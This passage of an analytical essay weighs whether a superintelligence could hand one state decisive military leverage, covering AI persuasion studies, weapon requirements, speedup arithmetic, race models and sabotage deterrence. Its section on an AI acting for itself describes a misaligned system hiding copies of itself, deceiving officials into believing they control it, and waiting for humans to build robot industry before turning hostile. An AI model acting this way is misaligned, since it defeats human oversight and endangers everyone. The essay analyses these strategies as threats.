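In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a company that had raised money for the same charity increased donations by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

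These effects mostly wore off. After 5 to 10 months, the AI's effect on participants in the policy experiments had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no effect on a new donation.

### From donations to surrender

The participants risked at most a pound, while a leader who surrenders may lose the country and perhaps his life. The participants had also agreed to take part and did not know who was trying to persuade them, whereas a president would know that the enemy had sent the message and could refuse to read it. Participants who knew more about a topic were somewhat harder to persuade. The AI's lead was 5.4 points among the better informed and 7.0 points among the less informed.

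Leaders also rarely decide alone. Suppose surrender needs a majority in a cabinet of five, and the AI raises each minister's chance of voting for it from 1 percent to 15 percent. If they decide independently, the chance of a majority is still less than 3 percent. It would be higher if a minister the AI had convinced then persuaded the others, but colleagues and generals could also talk a wavering minister out of surrendering.

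The targets may have AI advisers of their own. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* predicts that AI persuasion would work very well on people without such advisers. But it argues that advisers would prevent an enemy from manipulating leaders at will, because leaders would trust their own advisers more and the advisers could argue for the truth. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' study could barely tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones and found both about equally convincing, which casts some doubt on how much truth alone would help. An adviser would have to check the enemy's claims one by one, which AI can do quickly, and the leader would have to listen.

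This defense fails if the enemy controls the adviser. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that companies that build persuasive AI could gain influence by choosing which positions it argues for. A government that relied on a rival's models for advice would be vulnerable in the same way, even if it never received a hostile message. Large powers can avoid this by building their own models, but many smaller countries cannot.

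An attacker could also try to persuade the public. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes a campaign to convince China's elite that a war over Taiwan would be unwinnable, combined with an actual military buildup and a series of small demands. But nobody can predict which demand will provoke a violent response. Reaching enough people is also hard. If a tenth of a population had a conversation like those in the experiments, average opinion would shift by about 1.3 points at first and 0.2 points several months later, unless the conversations continued.

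Persuasion is probably more useful for preparing an attack than for replacing one. In 1941 Stalin dismissed repeated warnings that Germany was about to invade, and his army was badly unprepared when it did. An attacker with a good disarming strike would only need to make the enemy's leaders doubt their warning systems for half an hour, rather than persuade them to surrender.

### Scores

| | Breadth | Offensive effect | Decisiveness | Usability | Durability | Reliability |
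|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drones as used in 2025–26 | Land, sea and air | Mostly helps the defender on land; varies elsewhere | No | Yes | Months | For attrition, not for breakthroughs |
| Swarms of tiny drones with a large AI lead | Partly | Yes, against exposed targets | Not against silos or submarines | Yes | Until the victim finds one | No |
| Contagious pathogen, held by a state | Yes, through the people in every force | Unclear; also useful as a last deterrent | Against non-nuclear states, but slowly | No | Until vaccines arrive | No |
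| Contagious pathogen, held by an AI that needs no people | Yes | Yes | Possibly | Yes | Until vaccines arrive | No |
| Molecular manufacturing, if it works | Yes, by producing other weapons | Unclear | Unknown | Yes, if it does not spread | Until rivals copy it | Unknown |
| AI persuasion | Only if it moves the leaders | Unclear, since advisers can use it too | No | Yes | Most of the effect fades within months | No |

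The pathogen is the only weapon in the table whose usability changes completely depending on who owns it. The others would face the same obstacles under any owner: silos and submarines for drone swarms, chemistry for molecular manufacturing, and skeptical ministers for persuasion.

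## What a technology would need to give a superintelligent system decisive leverage

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner's argument that superintelligence would decide wars depends on how fast AI would produce new weapons, not on drones, pathogens or any other particular weapon. He expects AI to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that pace, an army would go from horses and rifles to tanks in a couple of years, to supersonic fighters and nuclear missiles a couple of years later, and then to stealth aircraft and precision bombs. A rival two years behind would always be fighting with the previous era's weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a similar speed-up.

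Speed matters because slow progress has given nuclear powers time to respond. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggests that one reason long-range missiles never overturned deterrence is that they improved in small steps. The United States would have been strongly tempted to strike first if it had suddenly acquired a full force of these missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines.

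This argument is harder to refute than a forecast about one weapon, because only one of many possible inventions has to work. It is also harder to test, because its defenders can always appeal to something nobody has thought of yet. Aschenbrenner's list includes "remotely deactivating all the nukes", but he describes no method. Still, somebody would have to build, hide and test whatever the AI invented, then use it on a victim who could hit back, so we can identify some of the weapon's requirements without knowing what it is.

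### Requirements for the weapon

The six criteria so far mostly concern what a weapon does once it exists. A state that relies on a temporary lead in AI also has to build the weapon before the lead runs out, using factories that already exist or that the AI can create in time. A better guidance program could go into thousands of missiles within weeks, while a new kind of interceptor needs a production line first.

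The preparations have to be hard to detect, or the rival will start work on a countermeasure. The owner also has to be able to test the weapon without revealing it. The United States managed this in July 1945, when it exploded the first atomic bomb in the New Mexico desert and told newspapers that an ammunition store had blown up. But that test only showed that the bomb would go off, and a test of that kind can't show whether an attacker has found all of a rival's submarines.

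Against a nuclear power, a weapon has to counter every form of retaliation, including bombers, cruise missiles and bombs that agents have smuggled in beforehand. The government that owns it also has to be able to aim it, limit the damage and stop it. This is harder if an AI designed the weapon, because the design may be too complicated for any human engineer to check. The government would then have to rely on the AI's assurance that the weapon works and can be controlled.

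The table applies these requirements to the proposals from earlier sections. The judgments are rough.

| | Quick to build | Uses existing industry | Hard to detect | Testable in secret | Stops all retaliation | Controllable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disarming strike backed by 100,000 interceptors in orbit | No | No | No | Only in part | Not cruise missiles or smuggled bombs | Yes |
| AI cyber weapons | Yes | Yes | Usually | Only on copies of the target | No | Doubtful |
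| Swarms of tiny drones | Unknown | Partly | Less so as the swarm grows | Yes, in small numbers | No | Probably |
| Contagious pathogen | Probably | Yes | Until vaccinations start | No | No | No |
| Molecular manufacturing | Unknown | No, but it could build its own | Probably | Partly | Unknown | Unknown |

The weapons that are quickest to build and easiest to hide are the least effective against a nuclear arsenal because submarines at sea would survive them. Interceptors would be the most effective, but deploying them requires years of rocket launches that anyone can watch.

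A clever enough invention might avoid this trade-off. Suppose an AI found a way to locate submarines using data from satellites already in orbit. The method's owner could deploy it quickly, because it needs only software, and could test it on its own submarines. Rivals would see nothing unusual. The method would work only if submarines leave some trace that the satellites can detect, and the owner would still have to destroy the submarines it found. But an invention that makes existing equipment much more useful is a better candidate for a decisive weapon than anything that has to be built in new factories.

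### How much faster a weapons program could run

AI can speed up thinking far more than it can speed up pouring concrete or flying test missiles. Suppose thinking takes up 60 percent of the time in a weapons program and AI does that part 100 times faster. The thinking now takes 0.6 percent of the original time, but the physical work still takes 40 percent. A ten-year program would therefore take about four years, a speedup of only about 2.5 times, and even an infinitely fast AI would barely shorten it further.

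In general, if thinking takes a share f of the time and AI speeds it up s times, the program speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. The last column of the table shows what happens if AI also makes everything else four times faster, for example by running robots around the clock.

| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster, the rest 4 times faster |
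|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.4 | 5.6 |
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 9.4 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 29 |

Aschenbrenner's scenario of a century of progress in less than a decade requires progress to speed up more than tenfold. If thinking takes 60 percent of the time, physical work must also become more than four times faster.

How much of the work is thinking depends on the weapon. About four-fifths of the Manhattan Project's money went to the plants in Tennessee and Washington State that produced uranium and plutonium, and only about 4 percent went to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. Spending is an imperfect measure of time, and designing the plants also took a lot of thought, but a genius at Los Alamos could not have finished the bomb much sooner, because it needed the uranium. By contrast, almost all the work of building a cyber weapon is thinking.

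The law also assumes that the AI runs the same program, only faster. A superintelligent designer might choose a weapon that needs fewer tests or uses parts that companies already sell, and it could replace some experiments with simulations. Much of the time in a modern weapons program also goes to budgets, contracts and waiting for decisions, which a frightened government could cut without any AI. The US Navy started developing the Polaris missile in 1956 and had it on patrol in a new type of submarine by the end of 1960. The speedup could therefore exceed 2.5, but a factor of 100 would require almost all the physical work to disappear.

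### How long the advantage would last

Being first helps only until the rival has a countermeasure. If the attacker needs three years to field a weapon, and the rival notices after one year and needs another two and a half to respond, the attacker's advantage lasts six months. If the rival notices only when the weapon is fielded, the advantage lasts two and a half years. If the rival notices after one year and needs only a year and a half to respond, it has a countermeasure six months before the weapon is fielded.

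To combine this with the previous calculation, suppose AI speeds up both the weapon and the countermeasure 2.5 times, and the attacker starts on the day it gets the AI. The weapon then takes a little over 14 months. The rival gets an equally good AI some time later, and the table shows how long the attacker's advantage lasts.

| Attacker's lead in AI | Rival notices a third of the way through | Rival notices only when the weapon is in the field |
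|---|---|---|
| None | 2 months | 12 months |
| 7 months | 4 months | 12 months |
| 2 years | 14 months | 18 months |
| Rival never catches up | 20 months | 30 months |

Pimpale estimates the American lead over China at seven months, which is within the range of 4 to 8 months that AISI gave in December 2025 for the overall gap between the best models and those that anyone can download. In this example, a seven-month lead adds less than two months to the attacker's advantage, whereas keeping the weapon secret adds about eight. The lead adds so little because the rival catches up in AI before it has to do most of its work.

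Four months would be enough for a strike that is over in an hour, but the government would have to decide on war almost as soon as the weapon was ready, with little time to check whether it worked.

The example may understate how long the rival would be exposed. If the countermeasure is mostly digging tunnels or building submarines, AI will not speed it up 2.5 times. A rival that still needed the full two and a half years would be exposed for about 20 months, even if it had the same AI from the beginning.

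Measuring a lead in months may also understate it. *Against racing to AGI* imagines AI advancing through capability levels, and suggests that being one level ahead might give no decisive advantage, but being at level 30 against a rival at level 15 might. A seven-month lead amounts to about one level if AI gains a level every six months, but about 30 levels if AI starts improving itself and gains one every week. This is why Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of only months could be decisive during a rapid intelligence explosion.

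However, the paper gives several reasons to doubt that anyone would get 15 levels ahead. Catching up is easier than advancing the frontier, partly because a laggard can train its own models on the answers of the leader's model. A well-resourced government could probably also steal that model. The paper rates AI companies' security at two or three on a five-point scale, on which only a five would keep out a determined state. Aschenbrenner's prediction of complete dominance therefore depends on the laboratories improving their security, and he himself writes that China could easily steal American algorithms unless they do so soon.

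### Factories that build factories

Besides better weapons, Aschenbrenner expects robots to take over physical labor, so that the leader's economy grows by tens of percent a year and produces millions of interceptors and billions of drones. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research organization Forethought likewise think that a century of technological progress in a decade "seems likely" if companies keep scaling up AI and nobody agrees to slow down (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026).

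The argument is that today's economies grow slowly because people are scarce. A factory needs workers, and a country cannot quickly make more of them. If robots could do the work, including building more robots, output could grow as fast as the robots could copy themselves. A robot workforce that doubled every year would be 32 times as large after five years.

Output of a single product has grown that fast before. American factories built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944, doubling output each year on average. But they did this by taking workers, metal and whole car plants away from civilian production. To keep doubling, robots would also have to expand the mines, power stations and chip factories that supply them, and the slowest of these to grow would limit the rest. Skeptics cited by Rendall and colleagues point out that even brilliant ideas have to get through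 procurement and production.

Growth of this kind takes a while to become decisive. Suppose a leader and its rival have economies of the same size, and the leader's starts growing at 30 percent a year while the rival's grows at 3 percent. After ten years, the leader's economy would be about ten times as large as the rival's. After seven months, it would be about 15 percent larger, and if the rival then grew at 30 percent too, the gap would stay at 15 percent. If robots doubled the leader's output every year, a seven-month lead would make its economy nearly 50 percent larger than the rival's, and a two-year lead would make it almost four times as large.

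The gap might change, however. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) contrasts two views of what happens to an early lead in AGI. On one view, rivals invest and imitate, as they did with earlier technologies, so the lead erodes and only the speed is uncertain. On the other, AGI lets the leader permanently limit its rival's ability to compete. The leader could, for instance, buy up scarce chips or metals, or threaten anyone who sold them to the rival.

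Rapid industrial growth would meet the scale requirement. A rival would see the factories on satellite photographs but might not know what they were for. Factories that make delivery robots this year could make armed drones next year, and few governments would go to war because a neighbor's economy was growing. An industrial boom might therefore hide preparations for war better than a secret weapons program, at least until the factories switched to weapons.

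### Genius and speed in battle

Even a state with far better AI would have to win the war, and Weisiger doubts that intelligence would help as much as people expect, because opponents in war learn to be unpredictable. If an attacker can advance by a northern or a southern road and the defender flips a coin to decide which to guard, even the cleverest attacker will run into the defenders half the time. Weisiger's historical example is Germany's attack on France in 1940. An AGI might have identified the route through the Ardennes as the best gamble available, but the attack could still have failed.

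This holds as long as both sides keep the same forces and information. If the attacker has sensors that show which road the defender is guarding, or enough robots to advance by both roads, the coin flip no longer protects the defender. The superintelligence Aschenbrenner describes would help mostly by inventing the sensors and building the robots, and much less by choosing the road.

Weisiger accepts that AI could direct drone swarms at superhuman speed or make a battlefield transparent, but argues that the enemy would concentrate on whatever gave the AI its advantage and destroy it. Modern firepower is so heavy that no system survives for long, so the army would depend on replacements. An army that starts with 300,000 drones, loses 10,000 a day and builds 3,000 a day runs out in about six weeks, no matter how well the AI flies them. Weisiger also thinks that much of the benefit of speed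 will come from AI well short of AGI, which would leave a rival with slightly older AI at less of a disadvantage.

Weisiger's argument is most convincing for the first years of AGI and for wars between advanced militaries. Robot factories could eventually remove the limit on replacements, and he expects the gap to grow between militaries that use AI well and those that don't. But he also expects well-supplied defenders with advanced AI to become even harder to attack, which would reduce the offensive effect of any technology both sides had.

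Weisiger's last point is that winning battles does not guarantee political control. The United States had more than enough military strength in Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose the kind of government it wanted. Superintelligence might change this too. Aschenbrenner imagines a dictator using millions of robot police and near-perfect lie detectors on his own people, and an occupying power could use the same machines abroad. But they would be no use until the attacker had dealt with the victim's nuclear weapons.

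The political scientist James Fearon agrees with Weisiger on that question. In his paper in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that AGI would not make a disarming strike reliable, partly because nobody can rehearse it against the real target. He is more worried that AGI could help small groups make biological or chemical weapons.

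The problem Fearon raises about rehearsal is the hardest for a superintelligence to overcome. A smarter system can build a better simulation, but the simulation still depends on facts about the rival's forces, which the rival can hide or change. A smarter attacker can also better estimate its own chance of failure, and may conclude that it should not attack.

### Surviving a period of weakness

The first state to reach AGI might gain a large but temporary advantage, and its rivals would have to survive until that advantage ended. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States prepare for this by making its AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter rapidly changing AI-enabled weapons. They draw on the Cold War, when both superpowers built forces that could ride out an attack and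 still retaliate. Their strategy aims to avoid disaster whoever is ahead, rather than to win the race to AGI or slow it down.

The strategy makes sense only if a country that falls behind can hold out, so it depends on the first mover's advantage being smaller or shorter than Aschenbrenner expects. But the strategy could also help shorten that advantage. In the earlier example, the attacker had six months because its rival needed two and a half years to respond. If the rival had prepared beforehand and needed only two years, the attacker would not have had those six months.

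Nobody can design a specific countermeasure to a weapon that nobody has imagined, but many useful preparations are general. Dispersed forces, spare radios and missile submarines would help against most of the weapons in the table above, whoever invented them. A country with these defenses would lose only to a weapon that defeated all of them at once.

Their RAND colleague Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts there will be a single moment when one state could seize control. He expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in thousands of small steps, so a country might be far ahead in software but hardly ahead in biology. Discoveries would still need validation and products would still need factories, so many advantages would take years to matter.

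This is probably right about factories and experiments, but gradual progress can still produce a large lead. Uneven progress would not necessarily help the rival either, because an advantage in a single field, such as finding submarines, could be decisive. Mazarr is more convincing when he says that slow, visible progress gives governments time to respond.

### Models that assume dominance

Several formal models seem to show that governments have to race to AGI, usually by assuming that the winner gets nearly everything and working out what governments would then do.

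*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* is the clearest example. Two states decide when to deploy AGI. Deploying it costs I, and π is the probability that it turns out to be safe. If it does, it produces a value V, of which the state that deploys second gets a share S. If it turns out to be unsafe, both states suffer the same catastrophe. A state prefers to go first once V exceeds

V = I / ((1 − 2S)π)

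The size of the catastrophe does not appear in the formula, because a state suffers it whether it or its rival deploys AGI. The paper concludes that even the risk of global ruin would not stop the race. In the paper's model of a nuclear first strike, by contrast, greater damage from retaliation makes an attack less attractive, because a state that waits avoids that damage.

The strength of the incentive to go first depends on S. Suppose deployment costs 10 and has a 50 percent chance of being safe.

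| Share that goes to the second state | Value at which going first pays |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20 |
| 25% | 40 |
| 40% | 100 |
| 50% | Never |

The paper sets S at about zero because, citing Bostrom, it holds that the first state to reach AGI would dominate the other in every domain. It adds that the losing state would have no credible second strike. Since dominance is an input to the model, the model cannot be evidence that AGI brings dominance. If the loser kept its submarines, or caught up after seven months, it would probably keep a larger share and have less reason to race.

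The same is true of the payoff table that *Against racing to AGI* uses to represent the case for racing. Each state gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing is then the better choice whatever the other state does. The paper objects that an all-out race would be so dangerous that both states would get only 1, but racing is still the better choice as long as the loser gets 0. If the loser instead keeps its independence and its nuclear weapons, and this is worth 1.5, a state whose rival races would do better not to race.

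*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a similar game between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring both countries the most economic growth, but each does best by sabotaging the other. Root then adds wonder weapons, which make the game less stable. This model also assumes that such a weapon is possible. These models are useful for working out what governments would do if they believed in the weapon, but they don't establish whether governments should believe in it.

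Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumption behind a race to superintelligence, that it would give its owner a decisive military advantage, also makes the race extremely dangerous. A rival that wants to survive would have a reason to start a war before the race ends. They also argue that a race would make the winner more likely to lose control of the system.

### When the AI acts for itself

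A state that commands a superintelligence already has factories, soldiers and territory, as well as cities it wants to keep. A system acting for itself would start with none of these. It could steal money and break into computers, but it would need people to build its weapons until it had robots that could. It might hire people who did not know whom they were working for. It might also stay inside a government's weapons program and let officials believe they controlled it, so that the government would supply the factories and the secrecy. Rendall and colleagues point out that a superintelligence could put one state at the top of the international order, but might take that place itself if it escaped control.

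A superintelligent system's main advantage would be that it could tolerate retaliation better than a government could. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggests, in a reply to the reader who raised this, that the military lead an attacker needs depends on what it values. A system that cares mostly about the distant future and can rebuild itself may be willing to strike with a fairly small lead, while a government that wants to protect its citizens needs a much larger one. The reply adds that leaders would also have less reason to avoid a war that killed their citizens if automation meant the economy no longer depended on those citizens.

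But a copy of an AI is of little use without a computer to run it. The files for a large model fit on a few disks, and the AI could hide thousands of those disks around the world. To do anything after a war, it would need working chips and a steady supply of electricity. Chips also wear out. If a tenth of the surviving ones failed every year and nobody made new ones, half would be gone in less than seven years.

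Replacing the advanced chips an AI runs on would be very difficult. Most of them come from Taiwan, and the factories there rely on machines that only one company, in the Netherlands, knows how to make. Those machines need parts from hundreds of other suppliers. To survive a nuclear war on its own, an AI would need robots able to do all of this work, along with mines, chemical plants and power stations. It would also need enough of each, in enough places, that some survived.

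Until it had all that, the AI would be vulnerable in much the same way as a state with a few large cities. Delaney notes that AI computing is currently very centralized and fairly easy to destroy. A few nuclear explosions high above a country could damage the power grid and the electronics in its data centers, setting AI development back by years. But a victim would have to know that an AI was responsible, and might blame the country where its computers were.

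People could do little, however, to threaten an AI that had a self-sustaining robot industry. If Aschenbrenner is right about economic growth, people would build most of that industry themselves because it would make them rich, so the AI might not have to build it in secret. It could wait for them to finish before doing anything hostile.

### Sabotage before the weapon exists

A government that expects a rival's superintelligence to destroy it has good reason to act early, while the rival's data centers are still vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of such action already restrains the great powers, a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, any state that made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI would face sabotage by its rivals, who would start with cyberattacks on its training runs and, if those failed, escalate to strikes on its data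 centers.

Delaney breaks the prediction into three premises and gives each a rough probability, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. China would have to expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence (70 percent). Its sabotage would have to delay American AI development by at least six months (60 percent). Finally, the United States would have to back down rather than risk a world war (60 percent). Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25 percent.

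A six-month delay is as long as the attacker's advantage in the earlier example. If the rival used that time to finish its countermeasure, the new weapon would give the attacker no advantage.

Mazarr thinks the threat is not credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and because there is no clear threshold for attacking. He also argues that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence, which worked because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to do so. Delaney replies that a threat can deter even if its threshold is ambiguous, and that a state could start with small acts of sabotage to show how seriously it took the danger.

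A government may sabotage a rival's AI project out of fear of a weapon that cannot be built. Karl Mueller, Frelinger's co-author, argues in one of the papers collected by Kreps and colleagues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, whether or not they are right. If a government wrongly concludes that a rival is a year away from being able to disarm it, it may attack the rival's data centers to prevent a strike that was never going to happen. Mueller suggests three ways to discourage this: protecting the data centers so that an attack would probably fail, threatening to retaliate, and reassuring the rival so that it feels less need to attack. Threats of retaliation work poorly against covert sabotage, because a government whose training run is ruined may not be able to tell who did it, or whether it was sabotage at all.
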